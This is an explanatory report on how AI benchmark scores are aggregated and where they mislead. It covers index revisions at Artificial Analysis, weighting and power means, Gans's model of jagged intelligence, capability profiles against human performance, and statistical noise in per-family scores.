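The human data are a likely reason. A correlation with the general factor shows which abilities vary together among people, and almost everyone who takes these tests can form lasting memories, so the data provide little evidence about a mind that cannot. Similarly, a survey of cars on the road would find no correlation between having an engine and top speed, because every car has an engine. Reynolds acknowledges that his weights are based on correlations and do not show which abilities depend on others. He presents the weights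 as provisional and proposes to revise them as experiments on AI systems become possible.

Even with good weights, higher scores on other abilities could still fully offset a low score on one. If the weak ability had a weight of 30%, three times the equal share, the uneven system would still average 68%. Weights express how much each ability matters, while the exponent determines whether other abilities can make up for a weak one, so an aggregate needs a defensible choice of both.

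### How the choice of tests moves a real index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, is one of the most widely quoted aggregates. It is a weighted arithmetic mean, and its frequent revisions show how much a score depends on what goes into it. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in January 2026. Aigazine, an AI news site, had listed Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 by 73 to 70, but in version 4.0 Claude was ahead of Gemini by 49 to 48.

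Version 4.1, released on 16 June, gave more weight to tasks for AI agents, with three such benchmarks making up half the index. Artificial Analysis also removed a test of following instructions because the leading models all scored too high on it. The table compares the new scores with those listed on 7 June by MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a leaderboard that republishes the results.

| Model | 7 June | Version 4.1 | Change |
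|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

Gemini went from about four points behind Claude to ten. The settings may not match exactly in every row, but nine days is too short for changes in the models to explain a shift this large. Gemini's relative weakness on the new mix of tasks probably existed before June, but the old mix gave it less influence on the average.

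Artificial Analysis released two more revisions in September. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2, released on 4 September. Three days later, version 4.3 introduced a harder set of programming and computer tasks and replaced a banking test with one on automating office work. The two models tied at 53 in this version. Artificial Analysis noted that the equal totals reflected different strengths, with Fable doing better on long office projects and scientific programming, and Astra on the two new tests.

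Version 5 of the index, released on 27 October, no longer included the benchmark that had the largest weight in June, and two new benchmarks made up 30% of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score in the open-weights group (models that others can download and run) with 46, although its weights were not yet available. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between that group and the leader had grown from 3 points to 12.

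Two tests account for more than half of the new gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks with a weight of 15%, Claude scored 59% and Kimi 34%, which adds 3.75 index points to the gap. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions with a weight of 10%, they scored 68% and 37%, which adds another 3.1 points. Kimi had the highest score of any model on a different test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, and Claude, the overall leader, was first on three.

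These revisions are reasonable, because a test that every leading model passes can no longer separate them, and public questions can leak into training data. But removing the tests that models do well on also lowers their scores, so the same score can mean different things at different times. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in early August, according to Artificial Analysis, and 51 a month later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a later leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. That score can't be compared with Opus 5's August result because the two come from different versions of the index. Raschka, who republishes the scores in an online gallery, stores the date of each set for this reason.

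Converting results to a common scale involves another choice. One test in version 5 produces Elo ratings, in which models gain or lose points in head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Raschka describes the conversion as (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1. Since the test counts for 15% of the index, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the divisor were 1000, the same lead would add 1.5.

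Some of the component tests penalize failures much more heavily than the index that combines them. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests office automation, a model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but breaking a safety or business rule reduces its score for the whole task to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this system in September, yet it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. In the index, a good score in science can still make up for a poor one in office work.

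An average of any kind cannot show an ability that its tests leave out. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the company's index as primarily text-based and in English. The company tests images, speech and other languages separately, so a model that cannot read an analog clock loses no points on the index.

### When an average is good enough

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limits and may not suit every use, but says it is more useful for comparing language models than any other single metric. A single metric is helpful because a person choosing among dozens of models cannot study each one's profile, and an arithmetic mean is easy to calculate, check and explain. If the weights match the buyer's mix of work, the mean also estimates the share of jobs the system will get right.

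Averaging also reduces noise. If each of the even system's ten scores comes from 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, while their arithmetic mean has a margin of about two. Stricter means lose much of this advantage because they depend heavily on the lowest score, so a couple of lucky guesses could change a ranking by harmonic mean. If the uneven system got three or seven questions right on its weak ability instead of five, its arithmetic mean would be 85.8% or 86.2%, its geometric mean 67% or 73%, and its harmonic mean 23% or 42%.

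The exponent does not affect the order when one system matches or beats another in every domain, which is common when a developer replaces an old model with a much better one. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so no power mean can put GPT-4 ahead. An average is also a reasonable guide when systems have similar strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in level. It is least reliable when systems with different profiles score close together, as Fable 5.1 and Astra did in September.

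A simple precaution is to print the lowest score next to the average. The even system would then show 86% with a low of 86%, and the uneven one 86% with a low of 5%. Readers would have to allow for chance, because the lowest of several scores is usually an unlucky one. With 100 questions per ability, a system whose true level was 86% on all ten abilities would typically have a lowest score of about 81%. A low of 81% would therefore be no cause for concern, but chance could not plausibly produce a low of 5%.

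## Why failures in use can exceed what the benchmark suggests

A buyer can't tell from a system's average and lowest scores how often its weak ability will matter at work. It can matter more than the benchmark suggests because the buyer's work may include a larger share of the tasks the system does badly than the benchmark does, and because a single job may need several abilities at once, so one weak ability can make the whole job fail.

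### A different mix of tasks

Suppose a system answers 95% of questions correctly on one type of task and 20% on another. If a benchmark takes 90% of its questions from the first type and 10% from the second, the system scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5%. For a user whose work is split equally between the two, its accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5%. The failure rate rises from 12.5% on the benchmark to 42.5% in use because the second type comes up five times as often.

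The same calculation works for any number of task families. If *b* is a family's share of the benchmark, *u* its share of the user's work and *e* the system's error rate on it, then

user's error rate − benchmark error rate = sum over all families of (*u* − *b*) × *e*

If the system had the same error rate on every family, the sum would be zero for any mix of tasks, so the mix matters only because abilities are uneven. The difference can also favour the user. Someone who takes 99% of their work from the strong family gets about 94%, well above the benchmark score.

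*Deployment weighting* means averaging the family scores again, with each family weighted by its share of the user's work. The wholesaler's two systems from the start of this report both averaged 78 when stock-keeping was one fifth of the test. The table shows their averages for other shares of stock-keeping, with the rest divided equally among the other four families.

| Share of stock-keeping in the work | System A | System B |
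|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.1 | 78.2 |
| 20% | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 40% | 60.5 | 77.8 |

An office that rarely handles stock should choose System A and a warehouse should choose System B, but neither could tell this from the published average. Most aggregates use fixed weights that are not tailored to any particular buyer. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and a general category 25% each. A law firm that does no scientific work would want to leave out science, which it can do only if it has the separate scores.

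Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty about the weak family, so a benchmark with plenty of questions to estimate its own average can have far too few to estimate the average for a different mix of tasks. If the 90/10 benchmark had only 100 questions, the 20% score would be based on two correct answers out of ten, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. The user with the equal mix could then expect anything from about 50% to 73%.

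### Gans's model of gaps in knowledge

A user's mix of tasks could differ from the benchmark's in ways that help or hurt the user. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), by a University of Toronto economist, uses a deliberately simple model to give a reason to expect that the difference will hurt.

Every task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together, and each task's correct answer is a number. The answers vary along the line as a random path called Brownian motion, in which the difference between the answers at two points follows a bell curve whose variance equals the distance between the points. Nearby tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but even a small change in the task can change the answer.

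The system knows the correct answers at scattered points. Between two known points it interpolates, which means that it draws a straight line from one answer to the other and reads off a value. This is the best guess available. In a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error at a distance *d* from the left-hand end is

*σ*² = *d*(*X* − *d*) / *X*

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and peaks at *X*/4 in the middle. Its average over the gap is *X*/2 − *X*/3 = *X*/6, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

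Gans illustrates the next step with a bridge. The pillars are the known points, and the planks between them sag more when the span is longer. The spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 2 metres of every 10 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Dividing by six gives an average error of 0.83 for the engineer and 1.13 for the walker. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*, and it also explains how most passengers can be on crowded buses when the average bus is half empty.

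In the full model, the known points fall at random, with an average density of *λ* points per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/*λ*, and the gap lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. A tester who counts every gap equally finds an average error of

1/6 × 1/*λ* = 1/(6*λ*)

A random task is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, in proportion to length. The average gap around a random task is therefore the average of *X*² divided by the average of *X*. For an exponential distribution the average of *X*² is 2/*λ*², which makes the gap around a random task 2/*λ* long on average, twice the ordinary figure. The expected error for that task is

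1/6 × 2/*λ* = 1/(3*λ*)

The factor of two comes from the random spacing. For any spacing, the ratio between the two errors is 1 + *CV*², where *CV* is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Perfectly regular gaps give a ratio of 1, and the bridge, with a *CV* of 0.6, gives 1.36. The ratio is larger for users whose harm rises faster than the error. If harm grows with the square of *σ*², for example, random spacing makes it three times what counting each gap equally would suggest.

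### Filling the gaps and seeing them

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with a higher density of known points. Doubling the density of pillars shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Both errors halve, with the engineer's average falling to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4. The system is better everywhere, but it is just as uneven relative to its own average, because the walker's average is still 1.36 times the engineer's and the walker still spends 80% of the journey on the longer spans.

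Failures can still become less common while the ratio stays constant. A walker who would accept an average span of up to 6 metres should refuse the first bridge and accept the second. The constant ratio also follows from the assumption that new known points arrive in the same pattern as the old ones, and developers can change that pattern by choosing where to improve a system. Suppose they can add one pillar to every ten metres of the original bridge. They could split the long span into two of 4 metres or the short one into two of 1 metre. The three resulting spans average 3.3 metres either way, so a test that counted spans equally would give both choices the same score. For the walker, splitting the long span cuts the average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while splitting the short one only cuts it to 6.6.

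The weights in a benchmark can therefore influence which weaknesses developers fix. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, start from the same concern. They observe that most benchmarks average their items uniformly, as if every item were equally valuable, and they derive weights that allow for the developer's response. With a single ability, the best weight is

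*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*)

Here *w* is the social value of improving the ability, *x* is how readily spending improves it, *s* is the amount of chance variation in the result, and *r* is the developer's dislike of risk. The best weight equals the social value when results are predictable and *s* is close to zero, but it is lower when results vary a lot, because a noisy target exposes the developer to more risk.

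Haupt and colleagues then compared OLMES, a collection of standard multiple-choice tests, with a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. Very few items corresponded to activities that workers wanted AI to improve, and the match was especially poor for the mathematics tests. This illustrates how far a benchmark's weights can be from a particular group's priorities, but the evidence is limited. The researchers used a language model, which people had checked, to identify the work activities each item involved. The survey also leaves out consumers, firms and everyone else with an interest in AI, as the paper acknowledges.

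A user can also benefit from knowing where the gaps are, even if nobody fills them. Gans sets the benefit of using an answer at 1 − *σ*²/*q*, where *q* is the user's tolerance for error, and the benefit of doing without the system at zero. A user who can't see the gaps must rely on the system for everything or nothing. Relying on it for everything is worthwhile, on average, only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*).

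On the original bridge, the average error is 1.13, so a user with a tolerance of 1 loses 0.13 per task on average. If the same user can see the pillars, they can rely on the system on every short span and within about 1.2 metres of either end of a long one, and do the other tasks without it. Their average benefit rises to 0.24 per task, even though the system is the same. With randomly spaced points, a user who would break even by relying on the system for every task gets about a third of the benefit of perfect answers by choosing when to use it.

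A capability profile is a rough map of this kind. It can't show the error on an individual task, so the real gain will be smaller than in the model. Users can fill in some of the detail through experience, but Gans points out that people who stop giving a system the tasks it once failed will not notice when a later version can do them. He also finds that seeing the gaps becomes less valuable as the system improves, because there are fewer bad answers to avoid.

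### How well the assumptions hold

The claim that users do worse than benchmarks suggest depends on the benchmarks counting every gap equally, regardless of length. Nobody can do this deliberately without knowing where the gaps are. Gans argues that tests often come close by giving each subject or task equal weight in the total score, as GLUE, an early set of language tests, did. But one subject may contain thousands of gaps of all lengths, and a random sample of its questions would fall into the long ones just as often as a user's questions do.

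Many benchmarks also overrepresent difficult cases. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and BIG-bench has 204 tasks, many of them rare. In an appendix, Gans himself treats both as probes of the worst cases, not as samples of normal work. Haupt and colleagues describe HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, three of the best-known tests in OLMES, as adversarially constructed, meaning designed to make models err. The Artificial Analysis index has also dropped tests that the leading models all pass. A benchmark that took all its items from the 8-metre spans would show an average error of 1.33, compared with the walker's 1.13, so it would overstate the error users encounter.

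The model also assumes that a user's tasks fall evenly along the line. People ask some kinds of question far more than others, and the popular kinds are probably well represented in training data too. If 90% of the walker's steps were on short spans, the span under each step would average 2.6 metres, well below the engineer's 5. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences on prompts that users submit, reflects real demand more closely, though its users' needs may differ from those of a particular company's staff.

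Other assumptions affect the size of the effect more than its direction. Gans shows that a random task is still more likely to fall in a large empty region when tasks vary in many ways instead of along one line, but the exact formula for the error may not carry over. If a few gaps are enormous, the ratio could be much larger than two. The model also explains only one kind of failure, in which a task is too far from anything the system knows. More known points might not have helped the models that recommended walking to the car wash, since they often had the knowledge they needed.

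The revised paper relies less on these assumptions. By 12 June, Gans (2026) had retitled it *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* and replaced its abstract at the National Bureau of Economic Research. The new abstract no longer mentions Brownian motion, the inspection paradox or scaling. Gans instead argues more generally that each organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, and that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark "exactly when" an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

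This is close to the earlier formula for task shares, but "most-used" has to mean "used more than in the benchmark". A user who takes 80% of their work from the strong family and 20% from the weak one gets 80%, below the benchmark's 87.5%, even though the system is good at most of the work. With that reading, the revised claim holds for any benchmark, whether its items are easy or hard. It does not predict in general whether users will be disappointed, which they can find out only by comparing their own work with the test. Gans therefore asks providers to publish results by task category so that organisations can apply their own weights.

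### Jobs that need several abilities at once

Even the right weights can mislead if each job is counted under only one task family. Suppose a job requires a system to read a contract, find the relevant clause and calculate a payment, and the system succeeds at these steps 98%, 97% and 50% of the time. The average is 82%, but if failures are independent, the system completes the whole job only 47.5% of the time (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.50).

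Failures may well not be independent, since a badly written contract could cause trouble at every stage, but this hardly matters in this example. The success rate is at most 50%, because every completed job needs a correct calculation, and at least 45%, because failures on 2%, 3% and 50% of jobs can spoil no more than 55% of them. Independence matters much more when no single ability clearly fails more often than the rest. If three abilities each succeed on 80% of jobs, the overall success rate is 51% when failures are independent, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 80% when they aren't.

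These limits assume that each ability works as well within the job as it does alone. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with problems that each need one step of common sense and one step of mathematics. It gave 61 language models the separate steps as well as the full problems. The models could usually solve both steps separately, but accuracy fell by nearly 30% on average when a problem combined them. Human non-experts did about equally well on the steps and the full problems.

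Some drop is inevitable when a problem needs two correct steps, because a model that gets each step right 90% of the time should solve only about 81% of the full problems. But Alazraki and colleagues found a substantially larger drop than on older benchmarks that combine two steps of the same type, where the same arithmetic applies. Switching between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to add difficulty. The experiment dates from August 2025, so the size of the drop may be different for current models. Longer prompts caused a related problem with the car-wash question.

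Multiplying separate scores gives a first estimate, which may be too high, or too low if the scores overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that few complex tasks use one ability in isolation. Advanced mathematics needs reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and understanding a film needs sight, hearing and working memory. If a system's score of 50% in mathematics already reflects its poor reasoning, multiplying by a separate reasoning score counts the same weakness twice. Some models of job tasks use a softened version of the minimum score instead of multiplying, but using them still requires knowing which abilities a job needs. The safest course is to test a sample of complete jobs alongside the separate skills. If the system does much worse on the complete jobs than its skill scores predict, how it combines the skills needs attention.

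### When one ability covers for another

People use systems like GPT-5 for long projects every day, even though GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. If abilities multiply, a zero on one should make any job that needs it impossible. These systems can still do such jobs because something else substitutes for the missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create a brittle illusion of general ability.

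A long context can stand in for memory. An AI coding assistant that can't remember a codebase from one day to the next can read all of it again each morning. A long context works as well as memory on a benchmark that provides everything the model needs in one prompt.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping the whole record of a task in the model's context window is inefficient and costly, can overload the model's attention, and fails to scale to work that builds up over days or weeks. If a hypothetical project adds 50,000 tokens of material each working day, a context of one million tokens is full after 20 days. By then, a system that has read the whole record once a day has processed 10.5 million tokens to keep track of one million. After that, a person or the system has to choose what to leave out. An early decision that seemed trivial may be dropped, then turn out to explain a fault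 two months later.

Search can similarly compensate for unreliable recall. A model that misremembers facts can look them up and answer from the documents it finds, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory that it can update from experience. Search helps with the first if the fact is in the searched documents and the query finds it, but it helps less with the second. A colleague who has dealt with a difficult supplier for a year knows to check the delivery address on every order, but a search will find that lesson only if somebody wrote it down. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real remedy might be a component that continually adjusts the model's weights to absorb new experience.

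Whether a workaround is genuine memory matters for measuring progress towards human-like intelligence, but customers may not care, just as nobody faults people for keeping diaries or looking things up. Customers need to know how long the workaround remains reliable. A tester can give a system an instruction and check whether the system still follows the instruction after an hour's work, a week's and a month's, using the same software as the customer. If performance is good for an hour and poor after a month, a benchmark of one-hour tasks will not detect the decline.

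## Measuring a profile against human performance

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* sets out a way to compare an AI system's capability profile with human performance. It divides cognition into ten faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
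| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habitual responses, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in a particular domain |
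| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

Problem solving and social cognition each draw on several of the other eight. The definitions cover what a system achieves, not how. The list differs from the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. Here, mathematics falls under reasoning and problem solving, and speed is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

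### A protocol in three stages

In the first stage, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, so that testers can tell what caused a failure. The tasks should stay private to keep them out of training data, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score by itself.

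In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The protocol tests a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. But if a system can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge measures how well it searches, and people without a search engine are not a fair comparison. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would probably do better on most tasks than adults in general, so a system would rank somewhat lower against them.

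The third stage turns the results into percentiles. A system's percentile is the share of people it outperforms on a faculty. Estimating it accurately requires a large sample. With 100 people, a system near the median has a margin of about ten points either way, and a claim that a system has reached the 99th percentile depends on a single person's result.

Each score in the protocol should also have a margin of uncertainty. Uncertainty increases when tasks are poor or repetitive, when they don't isolate the intended faculty, and when a system's answers vary between runs. More runs reduce only the uncertainty from varying answers, and don't correct a memory test that actually measures reading.

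According to the protocol, a system below the human median on any faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would also have significant weaknesses by that standard. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about 9% of adults would score above the median on all ten faculties. Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. On a task where nearly everyone scores between 96% and 100%, a system that scores 95% ranks near the bottom but may still be usable.

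The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describe hypothetical systems, partly because suitable tests don't yet exist. The paper acknowledges large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good benchmarks for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them.

### Tests that have appeared since

In the blog post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google opened a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Google asked entrants for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

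Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, includes a game in which a player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the benchmark's designers, describes a game in which Claude Haiku called its half-built farm a critical mistake and then kept building it. All five human testers found a second set of games, based on battles between creatures, quite trivial. But five testers are far from a representative sample, and even if all five had played perfectly, as many as 45% of adults could still struggle. zxsimon also concedes that Turn Bench doesn't closely match real use or show that its results hold when prompts are worded differently.

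Metacognition has received a more systematic test. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 items in six areas, one of which he developed for the competition. In the other five areas, each model could keep or withdraw its answer after giving it. The main measure is

withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Accuracy scores don't measure this gap, which is large for a model that withdraws its wrong answers and keeps its right ones, and zero for a model that keeps every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked ninth for accuracy but had the largest average gap, at 39 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked sixth for accuracy and had a gap of −1. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers in these five areas, although it had answered every item correctly in four of them.

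The finer details, such as how uneven Sonnet's profile is, are less reliable. Sonnet's gap was 93 points on the executive-function items and 8 on the learning items. But it answered 97.7% of the 88 executive-function items correctly, so it had only two wrong answers. The 93-point gap is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both of them and six of its 86 right answers. If it had kept one of the two, the gap would have been 43. Cacioli ran each test once and acknowledges that the differences between areas may partly reflect noise. The items are also public, and the scores compare models with one another, not with people.

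Some questions about social and moral judgement have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. For these, researchers can measure how closely a model's answers match people's. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers. It compared average human and model answers using *R*², the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video, while two halves of the human sample matched each other at 0.92 or better.

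This measures similarity to humans, so a model that avoided a common human mistake would score lower. The squared correlation also doesn't account for the overall level of the ratings, so a model whose ratings were all 20 points too high could still get a perfect score.

None of these projects profiles a real system across all ten faculties. *Gubernaut* (2026), which tests an add-on controller for AI agents, uses the ten faculties as a checklist but claims to have measured the controller's effect on only two of them.

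### The jaggedness profile and index

A percentile can't distinguish a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample from one that is far ahead. Morris and colleagues instead measure distance from the human average in standard deviations. If a model scores *x* on a task where people have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its score in the jaggedness profile is

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, limited to the range from −*C* to *C*

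They use 3 as an example of the limit *C*, which stops one enormous lead from dominating the profile. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these limited scores over all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their average:

*J* = √(sum of (*z* − *z̄*)² / *N*)

Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
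|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (%) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 | 75 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores +2.29 in mathematics and +0.47 in visual reasoning, so its index is 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved much more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

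Two benchmarks are far too few to establish how jagged either model is. Morris and colleagues use the figures to illustrate the method and don't endorse these particular benchmarks.

A high index is also hard to define, since hardly any individual person would score zero. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, the average index across people is about 0.4. About 7% of people would have an index of 0.91 or more, and about 3 in 1,000 would reach 1.50. On these assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more uneven than almost anyone, while Gemini 3 Pro was within the range of ordinary people. Publishing the spread of individual people's indices next to a model's would make the model's index much easier to interpret.

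### What can change the index

Four hypothetical systems, each tested on ten tasks, show what the index can't distinguish.

| Scores on ten tasks | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0, one at +3 | +0.3 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 0, one at −3 | −0.3 | 0.90 |
| All at +2 | +2.0 | 0 |
| All at −2 | −2.0 | 0 |

A superhuman peak raises the index as much as a weakness of the same size, though a buyer would welcome the peak and worry about the weakness. By design, the overall level of performance doesn't affect the index, and Morris and colleagues report the average alongside it in their example. The two numbers together still don't show which task is weak.

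The choice of human sample matters just as much. The Gemini example measures mathematics scores against competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, and visual scores against people in general. Suppose adults in general averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both models would then be more than eight standard deviations above the mean, which the limit would reduce to 3. The index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, even though neither model's answers had changed.

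That result depends on the limit. The older model's index would be 1.66 with *C* at 2.3, the 99th percentile of a bell curve, and 4.58 without a limit. The limit also applies to weaknesses. If people average 98% at keeping track of stock, with a standard deviation of 2 points, a system that scores 92% gets −3, and so does System A from the start of this report, which scored 8%.

The mix of tasks can matter just as much. If testers added eight more mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored +1.99 on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as its successor's. Its visual weakness would be unchanged but would make up only a tenth of the profile.

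The index therefore works best for tracking one series of models on fixed tasks with a fixed human sample. Even then, a fall in the index could mean that a new model has lost a strength. That did not happen with Gemini 3 Pro, whose separate scores improved on both tasks.

### Choosing what to profile

The same formulas work for any list of abilities. Besides cognitive abilities, Morris and colleagues consider practical skills, such as writing and coding, and the tasks people use AI for.

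A cognitive profile is compact and draws on a long research tradition. It could help explain a failure, but it may overlook abilities that people lack, and a buyer can't easily tell what a low score for attention means for processing invoices. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that researchers have not yet established how weaknesses in each faculty affect real work, and it says a company must separately test a system on the actual job before deploying it.

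Practical skills are easier to understand and already have many benchmarks, but it is hard to decide how many to include. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, lists 232 work activities, while the European Commission's ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. Any shorter list is partly arbitrary and would need regular revision as education and jobs change.

Profiles based on actual use come closest to measuring economic effects, but they lag behind events. They can also miss weaknesses, because people stop giving a system tasks they find it can't do, and those tasks then disappear from the records.

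Practical skills are usually the best starting point for a buyer. A cognitive profile is more useful to a developer who wants to know why several skills are weak at once, but only if the human categories also describe how AI abilities group together. The evidence on this is discouraging so far. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychological tests to text and gave them to 54 open-weight models. It sorted the tests into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition.

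If the groups correspond to real abilities, a model's results on two working-memory tests should help predict its result on a third. Hou and colleagues first predicted each score from the model's general level, then added its scores on the other tests in the same group. Adding those scores reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%, so the true benefit could be zero. When they tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tests into groups of the same sizes, about 15% reduced the error at least as much.

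The statistical test was probably sensitive enough to find groups as distinct as those in people. In 97 of 100 simulations with grouping of roughly human strength, no more than 5% of the random groupings matched the real one. The study covers only 13 tests and no closed models. Hou and colleagues also caution that their result doesn't prove the groups are equivalent to random ones.

Even a single psychological test can be too broad to summarize with one score. The models repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but repeated three digits backwards only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the comparison doesn't measure memory capacity, and people didn't take the text versions. Still, one score for "digit span" would combine a clear advantage with a clear weakness. A faculty score is safest as a summary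 of its tasks, with the score for each task family printed underneath.

### Telling a weakness from bad luck

Dividing a test into many families leaves fewer items in each. Consider a perfectly even system that gets 90% of items right in each of 20 families, and testers who use 25 items per family. The standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 25) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points

The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 78%. A reader who saw 90% overall and 78% for scheduling might conclude that the system is bad at scheduling, when it is just as good at scheduling as at everything else. The same noise raises the jaggedness index. If people averaged 80% in every family with a standard deviation of 10 points, this evenly skilled system would have an index of about 0.6.

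Looking at many families at once makes a misleading low score much more likely, a problem known as *multiple comparisons*. Any one family has a 3% chance of scoring 76% or lower, which would be reasonable grounds for suspicion if the testers had singled out that family in advance. The chance that at least one of the 20 families scores that low is 49%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of families. For an overall risk of 5%, each family gets 0.25%, so only a score of 68% or lower counts as a weakness. But this stricter rule would miss a family with a true success rate of 70% about half the time.

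Retesting on fresh items avoids much of this trade-off. Testers can use the first round as a screen, then retest any family that scored 76% or lower, using 100 new items. A family with a true rate of 70% has an 81% chance of being retested. In the even system, fewer than one family on average will score that low by chance, so the extra work is modest. On the new items, a family with a true rate of 90% will usually score between 84% and 96%, while one at 70% will usually score between 61% and 79%. Testers should judge the family by the new items alone, because they selected it for its low first score.

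The items also need to differ enough from one another. If testers make 25 items by changing the names and numbers in five templates, a system that misunderstands one template may lose five marks at once. When half the variation in results comes from the templates, the 25 items provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error rises from 6 points to about 10. A similar problem affects comparisons across models. The 54 models in CogBattery belong to 23 families, such as Qwen and Llama, so Hou and colleagues kept related models together when calculating their intervals.

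*Pooling* uses the results from all the families to improve the estimate for each one. The estimate lies between the family's own score and the overall average:

estimate = average + *w* × (score − average), with *w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *E*²)

Here *E* is the standard error and *T* is the standard deviation of the true success rates across families. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 7.2 points and *E* is 6 points, then *T* is √(7.2² − 6²), or about 4 points. This makes *w* about 0.31, so the estimated true success rate for a family that scored 76% is about 86%.

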